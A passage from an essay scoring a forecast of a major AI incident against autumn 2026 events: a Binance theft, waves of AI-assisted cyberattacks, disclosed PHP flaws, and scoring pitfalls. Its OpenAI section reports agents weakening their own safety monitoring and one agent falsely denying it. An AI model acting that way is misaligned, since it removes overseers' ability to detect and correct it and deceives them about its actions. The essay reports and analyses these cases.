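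Even if Zhao is right, analysing code may not require an agent. The theft might also have succeeded without AI, although months of extra work would have given Binance more time to catch the thieves.

The theft was not a loss of control, because people planned it for the money, so it cannot count in the main score. It should stay open in the misuse score until there is better evidence, which may come from the security company that Binance hired to review the attack. If the review finds that agents did an essential part of the work, a scorer who counts misuse will have to mark the forecast as having come true within about two weeks of being made.

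The theft is also weak evidence about whether AI companies are doing enough, because better protection of employees' computers might have stopped it whatever those companies did. Shah (2026) considered it avoidable in *The Largest Crypto Heist in History Could Have Been Avoided*, and Zhao blamed complacency at Binance.

### OpenAI's weakened monitoring

The clearest new example of loss of control came from OpenAI. On 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

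Neither case counts, because neither is known to have caused serious harm. They are still more worrying than their small effects suggest, because an agent that weakens monitoring makes a later accident harder to contain.

### The wave of attacks by people using agents

Most of the autumn's news was about misuse. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. It found that the attacks were faster and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reported similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. The British warning doesn't count because it describes a trend that began before the window, rather than a particular incident.

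Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is roughly eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the figures don't count either, because 13 of the 16 days fell before the Dublin speech and the number of reports doesn't show how much harm any one breach did.

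The FBI's notice of 5 December describes campaigns that have targeted several kinds of critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It lists 102 internet addresses but no victims (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Nobody can apply the severity rule without a known victim or loss. If one of these campaigns turns out to have disabled a power station, the attack would count toward the misuse score.

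Four days earlier, CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, had published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which reported "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. Several US departments, the CIA and the FBI had disclosed breaches in the preceding weeks, but AI's role in many of them is unknown. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reported that officials attributed most of that autumn's technology outages in the United States to technical faults.

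Canada announced on 30 November that it had detected apparently AI-enabled activity on government networks over several weeks. Global Rift reported that the prime minister, Mark Carney, confirmed "some data compromise". The government has not identified the intruder or the data taken. The most likely explanation is a criminal or a foreign state, but a scorer should record the cause as unknown until someone identifies the operator.

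In India, attackers used AI to help trigger unauthorised payments at banks and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). Any one of these attacks would count towards the misuse score only if it cost at least $100 million by itself and an agent had carried out an essential step.

On 21 October the security company Wiz disclosed serious flaws it had found with the help of AI in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Four European governments took some websites offline as a precaution, and public services stopped. The case counts in neither score because the event rule is about what an agent did. Here the researchers were trying to protect people, and the governments chose to shut the sites.

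| Event | Did an agent help cause harm? | Severe enough? | Did nobody ask for the harm? | In the window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weakened monitoring | It weakened a safeguard | No | Yes | Unclear |
| PHP flaws | No | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Binance theft | Not shown | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan's breach reports | Probably in some cases | Unknown | Probably not | Mostly before it |
| UK's "marked rise" | Yes | No single incident | No | Partly |
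| FBI's campaigns | Yes | Unknown | No | Partly |
| Indian payments | Unclear | Unknown | No | Unclear |
| Canadian networks | Apparently | Unknown | Unknown | At least partly |

### More attacks, but not clearly worse ones

Many companies reported a sharp rise in cyberattacks in October. Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to attacks, sell technology or insure against losses, and many put the rise in breaches between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Rapid7's count was up 41% on a year earlier, but its number of severe incidents did not change. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase.

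Rapid7's figures are the most relevant to Hassabis's warning because he expected incidents to become major, not just more common. But one company's customers are a small sample, and a month is a short time.

The volume of attacks could make some of them worse. Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps hacking victims, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. Canadian officials described attacks in which hackers chose a target and gained high-level access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. A hospital that waits days for expert help against an attack that fast may suffer much more damage than it would have a year earlier.

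### Common scoring errors

Both supporters and critics of Hassabis may be tempted to move the threshold after an incident. The Binance theft is so large that a supporter might stop asking whether an agent did any of it. If an agent accidentally caused a $150 million loss in 2028, a critic might decide that "major" had always meant deaths. Publishing a dated copy of the rules is the simplest protection against both.

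Late disclosures can also distort the score, so incidents should be counted by the date they happened. Two days after the speech, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to find or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). These incidents happened before the warning, so they don't confirm it, though a casual reader would think they did. A serious incident in December 2028 would count in Hassabis's favour even if the company didn't admit it until the following summer.

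If no serious incident has occurred by January 2029, the most common mistake will probably be to treat Hassabis's "could" as "will". He would have been wrong only if the chance was always negligible, and two years without an incident can't establish that. A Brier score requires a probability, so it can be calculated for a reader who wrote down 30% in 2026 but not for Hassabis, who gave no number.
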